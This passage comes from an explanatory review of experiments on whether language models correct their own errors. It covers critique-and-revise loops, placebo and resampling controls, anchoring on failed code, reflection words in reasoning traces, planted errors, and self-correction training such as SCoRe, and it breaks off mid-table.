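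The fall to 1% came from GPT-4's poor judgement of its own work. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring in 40 of the 100 runs but recognised none of them as correct. In 39 of those runs, it reported conflicts that didn't exist and then changed the colouring to an incorrect one. The other correct colouring remained the final answer only because there were no rounds left. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted just two of 100 correct colourings.

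In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, the content of the feedback made no visible difference once the checking program decided when to stop. GPT-4 did equally well with its own largely invented criticisms, a full and accurate list of errors, or just the word "wrong". Independent samples reached the same score, so seeing the earlier attempts didn't seem to matter much either.

GPT-4 did act on the feedback, though. When the message named one conflicting pair of points, GPT-4 gave them different colours 94% of the time. When the message wrongly named a pair that had no conflict, GPT-4 also changed that pair's colouring 94% of the time. Recolouring one pair can create a conflict elsewhere, and GPT-4 seems to have made these changes without checking the other points. A null effect on the score therefore doesn't show that a model ignored its feedback.

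With 100 networks, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points between the kinds of feedback. The loops also ran at temperature 0 and the 15 draws at temperature 1, so they aren't exactly matched.

### Generic feedback and plain retries

The original Self-Refine paper contains a partial placebo test. Madaan and colleagues replaced the model's specific feedback with generic feedback, such as a request to make the code more efficient, and also tried revision with no feedback.

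| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |

The feedback's content mattered most on the sentiment task, where specific feedback scored 12 points higher than generic feedback, compared with 1.5 and 2.4 points higher on the other two tasks. Generic feedback is an imperfect placebo, because a request for efficiency tells the model what the grader will reward. The score of exactly zero without feedback suggests that something went wrong in that condition. The test had no condition in which the model resampled without seeing its draft, so it can't show whether rereading the draft helped or hurt.

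*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) compared a plain retry with several kinds of reflection. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and each then retried only the questions it had missed. In the retry arm, the model was told only that its earlier answer was wrong. In the other arms, it also received a reflection, such as keywords for its errors, general advice, an explanation or a worked solution.

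In Renze and Guven's experiment, GPT-4's score rose from 78.6% to 82.7% with a plain retry, 83.2% with keywords, 84.0% with advice and 92.5% with a worked solution. GPT-4 saw the correct answer when it wrote these reflections, so the large gain from worked solutions is not evidence of insight. A program then removed the answer's letter and wording, but a worked solution still leads to the right option, and Renze and Guven acknowledge this indirect leak. GPT-4 had also seen the answer when it wrote the keywords and advice, but it answered only 5 more questions correctly with keywords than with a plain retry, and 13 more with advice.

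The retry alone recovered 41 of GPT-4's 214 failures, fewer than the 43 to 54 that random guessing would have recovered, assuming four or five options per question. Renze and Guven suggest that the model may have been more diligent the second time, or may have chosen its second most likely answer. Every retry told the model that its first answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether that information helped.

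All the gains were statistically significant, but this was almost guaranteed. The models never revisited their correct answers, so every discordant pair had to favour the second attempt. Recovering 13 of 1,000 questions would have been enough for p < 0.001.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) use the same scoring rule in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for a psychological test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to avoid questions already in published versions of the test, and three model judges decided whether each new question was valid.

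In each session, the model was asked for four questions and then replaced the ones that failed, either with no further help or after writing keywords, instructions or an explanation of the failure. The average pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441, but the second figure includes every question that passed in the first round, so it could not have been lower than the first.

The pass rate of the replacements is a better measure. The reported rates imply that about 27% of replacements passed, compared with 23% of first attempts, so most of the improvement could have come from trying again. When the models invented questions from scratch, only 13% of replacements passed, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they adapted existing trick questions, 44% of replacements passed, compared with 29% of first attempts. Trying again without any information about the failure shouldn't work better than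 a first attempt, so something else helped there. Knowing which puzzles the judges had rejected may have led the models to pick others, and the plain retry also gave them that information.

Plain retry was statistically indistinguishable from keywords and instructions. Explanations did better overall, by roughly one extra question according to Weatherhead and colleagues, but the advantage wasn't significant in six of the eight models individually.

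When a replacement failed, it had the same type of fault as the original about 85% of the time. A few types of fault were so common that random failures would have matched 75% of the time, but the excess of about 11 points is still evidence against the idea that the models were diagnosing their mistakes. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known question about lily pads, wrongly concluded that it wasn't part of the test, and submitted it again after reflecting.

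### Four arms on the same programming tasks

Unlike these experiments, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) cleanly separates the effect of a model seeing its own attempt from the effect of content. Verma tested small Qwen2.5-Coder models on the 378 short Python tasks of the MBPP+ benchmark. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program failed, the model got up to eight retries in each of four arms.

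In the resampling arm, the prompt contained only the original task. The placebo arm added the model's failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The feedback arm replaced the notice with the real test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the returned value. The reflection arm added an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program. All retries ran at a temperature of 0.8, and the tests determined when retries stopped in every arm, so no arm had an advantage in stopping.

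| Model | One attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with feedback than with a single attempt. By the formula for the four arms, the extra attempts raised the score by 18.3 points, seeing the failed program lowered it by 6.1, and the content of the test output added nothing. Of the 164 tasks the model had failed at first, resampling recovered 69 and each of the other arms recovered 46.

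Seeing the failed program made results statistically significantly worse for the 1.5B and 3B models, but at 7B the arms performed about equally well. Resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every size. For the smallest model, it used 63,000, compared with 129,000 for feedback and 345,000 for reflection.

Test output comes from outside the model, so the feedback arm doesn't test self-criticism. The closest test is the difference between the reflection and feedback arms, which was 0, 0.8 and 1.8 points for the three sizes. A written diagnosis may have helped the 7B model slightly, but the reflection arm also produced more than twice as much text, so the extra length could explain the gain.

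Verma describes the content of the test output as having no detectable effect, but a small benefit remains plausible. Verma repeated the experiment with an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model and with two DeepSeek-Coder models. Across all six configurations, feedback minus placebo was 0, 2.6, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 1.6 points. No difference is significant, but all are zero or positive. The configurations share the same tasks, and two use essentially the same model, so this is weaker evidence than six separate trials. The results still fit a benefit of one or two points better than no benefit.

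### Anchoring on a failed attempt

Verma proposes that a model anchors on its failed program, much as a first figure pulls people's later estimates toward it. A model shown that program tends to make small edits, whereas a fresh attempt can take a different approach.

To test this, Verma measured how similar each program was to the one before it. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model had seen that attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. This confirms that the models were editing their previous attempts. A good repair may change only one line, so editing isn't necessarily harmful, and the harm must come from starting with a program that wasn't worth repairing.

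Stronger models lose fewer points from seeing the failed program. The loss ranged from 13.8 points for the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, to 1.9 points for the strongest, Qwen's 7B model. Verma reports a correlation of 0.96 between this loss and first-attempt accuracy. Part of that is arithmetic, because a weaker model fails more tasks and so has more opportunities to lose points. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the loss was between 14% and 18% in the four weakest configurations, with no clear trend among them, then fell to 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. Anchoring does seem to hurt stronger models less, but the evidence for this comes mostly from two models.

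A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. Verma checked this by adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant effect. That test appears to have used first attempts rather than retries, so it doesn't fully rule out distraction.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, directly measured how a failed attempt affects a model's chance of repeating it. Six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters wrote commands for simulated office software. Gumaan calculated how likely each model was to write a particular faulty command before it had appeared in the conversation, and again after it had appeared with an error message. The average probability of choosing the faulty command from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

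Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the command had worked. This placebo alone produced most of the increase. On the office tasks, the presence of the faulty text accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second set of tasks, on program repair, Python's real error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the program's text pulled them toward it far more strongly.

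Gumaan made these faulty commands and programs by altering correct ones, so that every model would get the same errors. Since the models hadn't written them, "anchoring on one's own attempt" may be too narrow a description. Any failed attempt in the prompt might have the same effect.

Telling the model not to repeat the failed command didn't reduce its tendency to repeat it. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong reduced that tendency by 76%. Deleting the failed attempt didn't help when the model always chose its most likely next word, because the same prompt then led to the same mistake. Blind resampling needs some randomness to work, so Verma set the temperature to 0.8 for retries.

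### İşcan's trial on the hardest cases

İşcan's 290 cases came from three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP+ and HumanEval+. All eight earlier attempts at each case had failed. Every arm allowed four new programs per case. A case counted as solved if at least one program passed both the public tests, which supplied the feedback, and a further set of tests that never appeared in any prompt.

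The trial had five arms, and İşcan later added a sixth that contained only the retry instruction.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| The instruction and its failed program | 8 |
| The instruction, its failed program and generic bullet points (placebo) | 11 |
| Up to six failed public tests, without the program | 15 |
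| The instruction, its failed program and the failed tests | 26 |

İşcan's placebo kept the program, instruction and layout of the full feedback but replaced each failed test with a general statement about requirements. Both versions had the same number of bullet points and almost the same average prompt length. An automated check tested whether the placebo contained any function names or test values, to make sure it had none.

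When the model saw its failed program with placebo text, it solved 15 fewer cases than with resampling. With real feedback, it solved 15 more than with the placebo, gaining 22 cases and losing 7. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction to try again made little difference on its own, so it didn't cause the drop.

Resampling and the full feedback each solved 26 cases, but only six cases were the same. Resampling with and without the retry instruction, which are almost the same treatment, had only eight solved cases in common. On cases this hard, even repeating the same procedure would probably solve a largely different set, so the small overlap is not good evidence that resampling and feedback suit different problems or that combining them would do better.

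The anchoring explanation fits one result less well. The models that saw failed tests without the program solved 15 cases, 11 fewer than resampling, even though they had no program to anchor on. The gap is barely small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, test results may distract small models or lead them to focus on satisfying the examples they have seen.

The advantage of real feedback over the placebo was also unstable. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo yielded two more solutions than real feedback. İşcan then ran a follow-up on 69 cases in which the failed program already passed at least a third of its public tests, because these near misses had looked most promising for repair. Real feedback yielded six more solutions than resampling, which could be chance, but only one more than the placebo. The placebo therefore yielded five more than resampling, so showing a model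 its own attempt may have helped when the attempt was nearly right. That would fit Verma's explanation that the harm comes from anchoring on a bad program, though five cases are too few to settle it.

### Why the two trials differ on content

Verma's and İşcan's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Verma concludes that test output adds nothing detectable to a placebo, while İşcan's main trial found a clear advantage. İşcan counted only failed cases, and content raised the share solved by 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.8). Verma's percentages cover all 378 tasks, including those the model solved on the first attempt. Among the tasks that failed at first, the content effect in Verma's six configurations ranges from 0 to about 6.6 percentage points, and most of these values lie inside İşcan's interval.

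Case selection may explain some of the remaining difference. Verma's tasks had failed only once, and many of those failures were bad luck, since resampling recovered 42% of them for the 1.5B model. In İşcan's trial, resampling recovered 9%. Information about an error matters less when the model can solve the task by trying again, so the benefit of good feedback should be easier to see where trying again rarely works.

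The hidden tests probably don't explain the difference. Verma's feedback quoted inputs from the tests that decided the score, so a model could in principle have written a program to handle just those inputs. İşcan's scoring made that harder. The feedback's content should therefore have looked more useful in Verma's trial, but İşcan found the clearer advantage.

The form of the placebo doesn't explain the gap between the trials either. Verma's placebo was a brief notice, while İşcan's was a set of general remarks that might have confused a small model. But İşcan's trial also had an arm with only the failed program and the instruction, which is close to Verma's placebo. Real feedback beat that arm by 18 cases, so a placebo like Verma's would have widened the gap.

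Model size could affect how much real feedback helps compared with a placebo, but the evidence is limited. Both trials used Qwen's 1.5B model on MBPP+. In İşcan's trial, that model solved six of its 47 cases with real feedback and two with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Verma found no difference. The two smaller models accounted for 12 of the 15 cases in real feedback's total advantage in İşcan's trial, but they also supplied most of the cases.

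The evidence is stronger for the loss from seeing a failed program than for the benefit of content. The loss appears in both trials, it was large for the models up to 3B, and Verma reproduced it in a second model family. The benefit of content is smaller, and measuring it properly would require a trial with several times as many failed tasks.

### Whether stronger models make more use of content

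An accurate critique can still have no effect if the model can't act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tested this on writing tasks by varying the sizes of the critic and the reviser separately. Larger critics wrote better critiques but produced little extra improvement on average. Larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely and gained more from them. A null result with a 1.5B model may therefore be weak evidence about how a much larger model would use the same feedback.

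*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with feedback that was always correct and complete. The tasks had requirements that a program could check, such as an exact word count. After each failed draft, the model received a list of every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

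These scores don't isolate the effect of the critique's content, because they include successful first drafts and the benefit of extra attempts. The main experiment also had no placebo arm, though a suitable placebo would be easy to write. It could say that the length was wrong without saying by how much or in which direction.

Jiang and colleagues ran a different kind of control on ten smaller models. They kept the draft the same and changed only the number of words the feedback asked the model to add or remove. If the feedback's content affects the revision, larger requests should produce larger edits. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits matched the requested changes fairly closely. Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical edit left the word count unchanged for every request tested between removing 10 words and adding 20.

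Gemma finished only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. Its edits were about the right size, but each draft had to contain both the exact number of words and certain phrases. Similarly, when GPT-4 recoloured single pairs, it followed the feedback but still usually failed the task.

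## Reflection inside a single chain of reasoning

In a refinement loop, a prompt separates the first answer from the revision, but reasoning models often revise without one. Developers train these models, usually by rewarding correct final answers, to write out their working at length before they answer. This working, called a trace, often contains remarks like "Wait, let me check that". GPT-3.5 needed two further prompts to fix the gift-bag sum, but a reasoning model might fix it within a single output. It might write that 12 guests will come, start to multiply by 0.75, stop because this would subtract the no-shows twice, and carry on to $24.

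It is harder to tell what caused an improvement when a model reflects inside a single chain of reasoning than when it critiques and revises its answer in a loop. With a loop, the experimenter has a first answer and can resample it or replace the critique with a placebo. In a single reasoning trace, the model decides whether and when to reconsider, and there is no first answer unless a researcher designates one at some point in the text. Comparing traces with and without reflection isn't a good substitute, because a model may reflect more when the problem is hard or its reasoning has gone wrong. Researchers have therefore either looked for complete answers that appear before the end of a trace or altered the trace to see what the model writes next.

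### What follows the first complete answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model read each trace and marked every line that gave a candidate answer, right or wrong. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. For example, a gift-bag trace with the candidates $18, $18 and $24 would contain one repetition and one correction.

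Over 90% of the steps from one candidate answer to the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models produced more candidates on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures make correction look rarer than it is. The 426 candidates came from 100 traces, so an average trace had about three steps between candidates. If 2% of those steps were corrections, about one trace in 15 would contain a correction. An accurate model also has nothing to correct in most steps, because they start from a right answer.

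Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer and had it answer immediately. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and it used 29.9% fewer tokens. By this measure, the text after the first candidate removes about a fifth of the errors the model would otherwise make. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the method, because a small trained model detected the candidates and could have stopped some traces too early.

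Redrawing answers at random wouldn't raise average accuracy, so the text after the first candidate answer must be doing more than that. The model may be finding its mistakes. It may also be deriving the answer several times and taking a majority vote within one trace. Ten traces that stop at the first candidate use about as many tokens here as seven complete ones, so comparing a vote among ten short traces with a vote among seven complete ones would show whether the reflections improve accuracy more than the extra traces do.

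### Reflections as training material

The same researchers tested what models learn from traces with a lot of reflection. They took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of the training set, cutting the traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using 28 million tokens each time.

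When Qwen3-8B wrote the training traces, models trained on the longest version scored an average of 4.05 points higher than models trained on the shortest. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. The longest version contained about half as many problems as the shortest, so the gain didn't come from training on more problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on repeated derivations exposes a model to more ways to solve a problem, which would help its first attempt.

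These traces could hardly have taught the models to correct errors, since most of the extra text confirmed answers that were already right. A second experiment therefore used 6,000 problems and varied the share of traces containing a step from wrong to right, from 0% to 100%. Llama's chance of following a wrong candidate with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, with no trend. Qwen's results were similarly flat. Imitating corrections didn't make either model better at correcting itself.

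### Revision before the first candidate

A model can abandon a method or fix a slip before it states its first candidate answer, and between 52% and 83% of the tokens come before that point. In the imagined gift-bag trace, the model corrects itself before it reaches any total, so Kang and colleagues' method would count $24 as a correct first try. On harder problems the first candidate comes later, which leaves more room for revisions that the method can't detect. Their results are good evidence that models seldom change a finished answer, but "first-try" accuracy may already include a lot of self-correction.

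*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines this earlier part. The researchers cut traces at successive points, prompted the model for an answer, and measured the probability it gave to the correct one. This probability often jumped suddenly instead of rising gradually. Some uses of "wait" came before the jump, while the model was still reconsidering its approach. Others came after it, when the answer was in effect settled and the model was only rechecking it, so counting the word is a poor way to count revisions.

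"Wait" is also more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the average probability of starting a paragraph with "Wait" was 25.75% in wrong traces and 15.40% in right ones. This could be because models reconsider more often after making a mistake, so it doesn't show that the word causes errors.

### Traces that change course

The same problem of interpretation affects a much larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The study searched more than a million traces for changes of plan, counting a trace only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then actually changed its plan.

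| Model and task | Traces that change course | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

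The paper's main comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16.44% accuracy when the model did not change course and 2.57% when it did, is misleading because it pools all the tasks. These include sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved and on which it changed course in 14% of traces. The paper also reports two conflicting rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the detailed results.

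Much of the gap in mathematics comes from differences in problem difficulty. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for which problem the model was attempting, the gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 37.9 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. The advantage on crosswords shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, and the remaining 3.3 points could be due to chance.

The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm. When a model attempts the same problem twice, an attempt that runs into trouble is more likely to change course and more likely to fail. A better test would be to continue the same half-finished trace both with and without a change of course.

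The mathematics prompt allowed only 750 tokens, which may have lowered the accuracy of traces that changed course, because a model that started again halfway through had little room to finish. DeepSeek-R1's low accuracy also suggests that the set-up was restrictive, since R1 scored 91.9% on the same benchmark in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

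d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for insight in a stricter sense. They saved copies of each model at intervals during training and searched for problems that the earlier copies had nearly always failed, but on which a later copy did better when it changed course. Such cases were very rare, and at least one of them looks like a marking error. In this example, the graders had accepted one of eight attempts, and that attempt was the only one to change course, so the recorded gain was 87.5 points. The problem asks for a sum of absolute values, which comes to 27, but the recorded answer is −1/27. Even a real success in one attempt out of eight would be weak evidence of insight, since chance alone can produce one after a run of failures.

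### Banning the words

One way to test whether a model needs its reflections is to prevent it from writing them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it almost impossible for the model to choose any of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively".

Accuracy hardly changed in the larger models. On the AIME 2025 math contest, QwQ-32B went from 66.7% to 68.0% while writing 31% less, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 59.3% to 62.7% while writing 23% less. Qwen3-32B fell from 66.7% to 64.4% while writing 14% less. The contest has 30 problems and each model attempted them five times, so QwQ-32B's gain is two more correct attempts out of 150.

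The ban hurt smaller Qwen3 models more, which had learned to reason by imitating the traces of larger ones. They lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 but far less on easier problems. Wang and colleagues think that without these words the smaller models fail to check their work properly. The drop could also occur because the ban disrupts the writing style the models learned. The list also includes everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any", so a useful control would ban equally common words unrelated to reflection.

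The ban also doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution to an equation and substituted its final values into both of the original equations. The experiment shows that the larger models can do without the usual words for reflection, and probably without many of the repeated checks that follow them, but it can't show how well they would do with no checking.

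### Planting an error

A model may leave an error in its reasoning because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To tell these causes apart, researchers can plant a known error and vary the conditions under which the model continues.

Silver and colleagues had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then changed a detail, such as a number or an operator, and the original model continued as though it had written the altered text. With the planted error, R1 solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96.4% without it. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%. Some ordinary models therefore correct themselves without a prompt, but much less reliably than R1.

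Silver and colleagues repeated the test with openings written by another model. This made little difference to the scores of R1 (87.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B (46.4%), but QwQ's score fell to 24.0%, from 66.4% with its own openings. The researchers suggest that QwQ only starts checking itself when the text is in its usual style.

In Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, the planted error stays the same but its place in the conversation changes. Either the model's own reply contains the wrong answer, and the model continues from there, or the user's message contains it, and the model writes a new reply. The question and the error are identical. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it evidently has the knowledge to do so, and a failure to correct the same error in its own reply needs another explanation. Tsui measures the difference as

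blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the three parts of the benchmark.

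| Condition | Trivial questions | School problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

The design varies only which speaker the conversation attributes the error to, and Tsui limits the claim to this "conversational role". The models being tested hadn't written the errors in either condition, so the difference isn't one of authorship. Silver and colleagues kept the text in the model's reply and varied who had actually written it, which made little difference for most models. Together, the two experiments suggest that the role matters more than who wrote the text.

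The two roles also differ in whether the model can stop. After a complete answer in its own reply, a model can stop, as one does in Tsui's example right after stating that 1 + 1 is 3. After a user's message, it has to write something, and it may solve the problem afresh without looking for the error. The 88.1% on school problems is about what such models score when they answer similar questions normally. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to keep writing.

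Adding "Wait" or "But" makes the model keep writing. "But" helped less than "Wait" on all three parts, so the choice of word matters. Both words hint that something is wrong, however. Adding a neutral word such as "So" would show how much of the benefit comes just from continuing.

Another of Tsui's experiments avoids this problem because it adds no text. Tsui measured how two models' internal activity differed on average between the two roles, then subtracted that difference as each model processed the end of a wrong answer in its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. This is good evidence that the role itself affects correction, at least in that model. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this aspect of the models' activity, so it probably works differently.

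Tsui also found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot. They learn from traces full of words like "wait" and "but", whereas a typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains none. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Some of that reduction came from worse performance on errors in the user's message, because the blind spot is measured as a ratio. On school problems, though, accuracy with the error in the reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement there was real.

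### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Models correct their own mistakes much less often than planted ones. When Tsui put errors that models had made naturally into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Under the same condition, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted errors in school problems, but only 6.4% of its own errors in one collection of mathematics problems. The difficulty of the problems explains part of the difference, since leaving out the hardest sources raised the 6.4% to 12.5%.

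The kind of error probably matters as well. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the planted error gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times the normal rate, when the problem gave it as 1.2 times. Llama 3.3 70B then pointed out the discrepancy, which it could find by rereading the question. When a model makes a mistake naturally, it has assigned the wrong step a fairly high probability, and whatever led to the error may also keep the model from detecting it later. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be too easy, and they suggest using wrong continuations that the model itself is likely to produce.

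Tsui likewise cautions that the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. Tsui treats the natural errors that models corrected as ones they had the knowledge to catch. But these were selected failures, and the models might have got some of them right by trying again.

Self-Correction Bench also contains no correct answers that a model could wrongly change, so a model that abandoned every answer after "Wait" could score very well on it. Measuring the overall effect of "Wait" requires a normal mixture of right and wrong answers.

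### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran such a test on mathematics problems. After each model had answered, they queried it again under the same settings with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider".

| Model | First pass | Second pass | Change | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | +8.41 | 50,574 | 23,500 |
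| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | +5.97 | 2,156 | 1,309 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | −4.19 | 27,106 | 36,439 |

Resampling alone would not produce such lopsided changes, so something in the second pass helped the Qwen models and hurt Llama. Llama's result also shows why a benchmark made up entirely of errors can mislead. In Tsui's experiments, "Wait" made Llama 3.1 8B much better at correcting planted errors. Here, a further-trained version of the same model lost accuracy after a similar cue because it also changed right answers to wrong ones.

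The gains in the Qwen models don't necessarily come from the cue, because they are measured against the first pass, not against an equally long second pass or continuation without the cue. Any second pass gives the model more text to work with and, under a tight token limit, may give it another chance to finish. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other wordings on the smallest model and found similar patterns with each, so the exact phrase may not matter much. But all three suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong, so they can't replace a neutral control.

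d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose by 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of its answers and by 5.8 points on the rest. But regression to the mean would produce some of this difference, because an unusually uncertain attempt is often a worse one than usual for that problem.

The paper's two statistical models give different estimates of the effect of uncertainty. Both adjust for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. Greater uncertainty more than doubled the odds of a correct second answer in the experiment with the three other wordings, but raised them by only 2% in the much larger main sample, an increase that could be due to chance.

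### Asking for richer reflection

The cue to reconsider leaves the model to work out what kind of reflection is needed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, distinguish several kinds, including checking for errors, explaining their causes, and changing strategy. They classified 277,534 steps from reasoning traces, mostly using a language model, and found that the checks after an answer were mostly shallow and rarely led to real changes, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' results. The language model's labels matched experts' labels well overall, but less well on some of the rarer kinds of reflection, such as explaining the cause of an error.

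Chen and colleagues then prompted for richer reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, and 43 of them (reported as 69.3%) were corrected. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

Fixing 43 of 62 cases is encouraging, but the cases were chosen because the first attempt had failed, so the result needs comparing with a plain re-run of the same cases. If re-running fixed 30% of them, as in the earlier 100-question example, it would fix about 19, and richer reflection could account for at most 24 of the 43 successes. Some of those 24 might be due to the additional text, so a third group of re-runs should get a prompt that asks for equally long working but no diagnosis. The same prompts would also have to be tried on traces that ended correctly, to measure how many right answers the richer reflection turns wrong.

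## Models trained to correct themselves

A cue such as "Wait" leaves a model's parameters alone, so its first answers stay the same. Training changes the parameters, and it can improve the first answer, the revision or both. The final score mixes the two:

change in final accuracy = change in first-answer accuracy + change in the net gain from revision.

Suppose training raises first-answer accuracy from 50% to 60%, and revision adds nothing either before or after training. The final score is ten points higher, but the model is no better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues found something close to this: training on traces full of reflection mostly improved the models' first candidate answers. To credit revision, a study therefore has to report accuracy for both the first and final answers, and include a second model that had the same amount of training without any revision.

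### SCoRe

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and here the model was rewarded for correct answers, using an answer key that was available only during training. At test time, the model attempted a competition problem from the MATH benchmark, then received a fixed instruction that said there might be an error and asked for a rewritten solution.

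In one example, the model trained with SCoRe was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, got 24, and correctly answered 3. It never mentioned the earlier error, so any gain from SCoRe comes from a second attempt rather than a written critique.

Simpler training methods failed. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own successful corrections, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. When they fine-tuned it on wrong answers paired with right ones, plus pairs of two right answers, it stopped changing its answers altogether. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers together, but the model soon rarely changed its first answer, which Kumar and colleagues call "behavior collapse." On the training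 problems, getting the answer right at once and repeating it earns the same reward as correcting a mistake, and the first strategy seems easier to learn.

SCoRe tries to prevent it in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and penalises first answers that drift from the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with an equal penalty for the reverse. The table shows results on 500 problems, with fixed and spoiled answers as percentages of all problems.

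| Model | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
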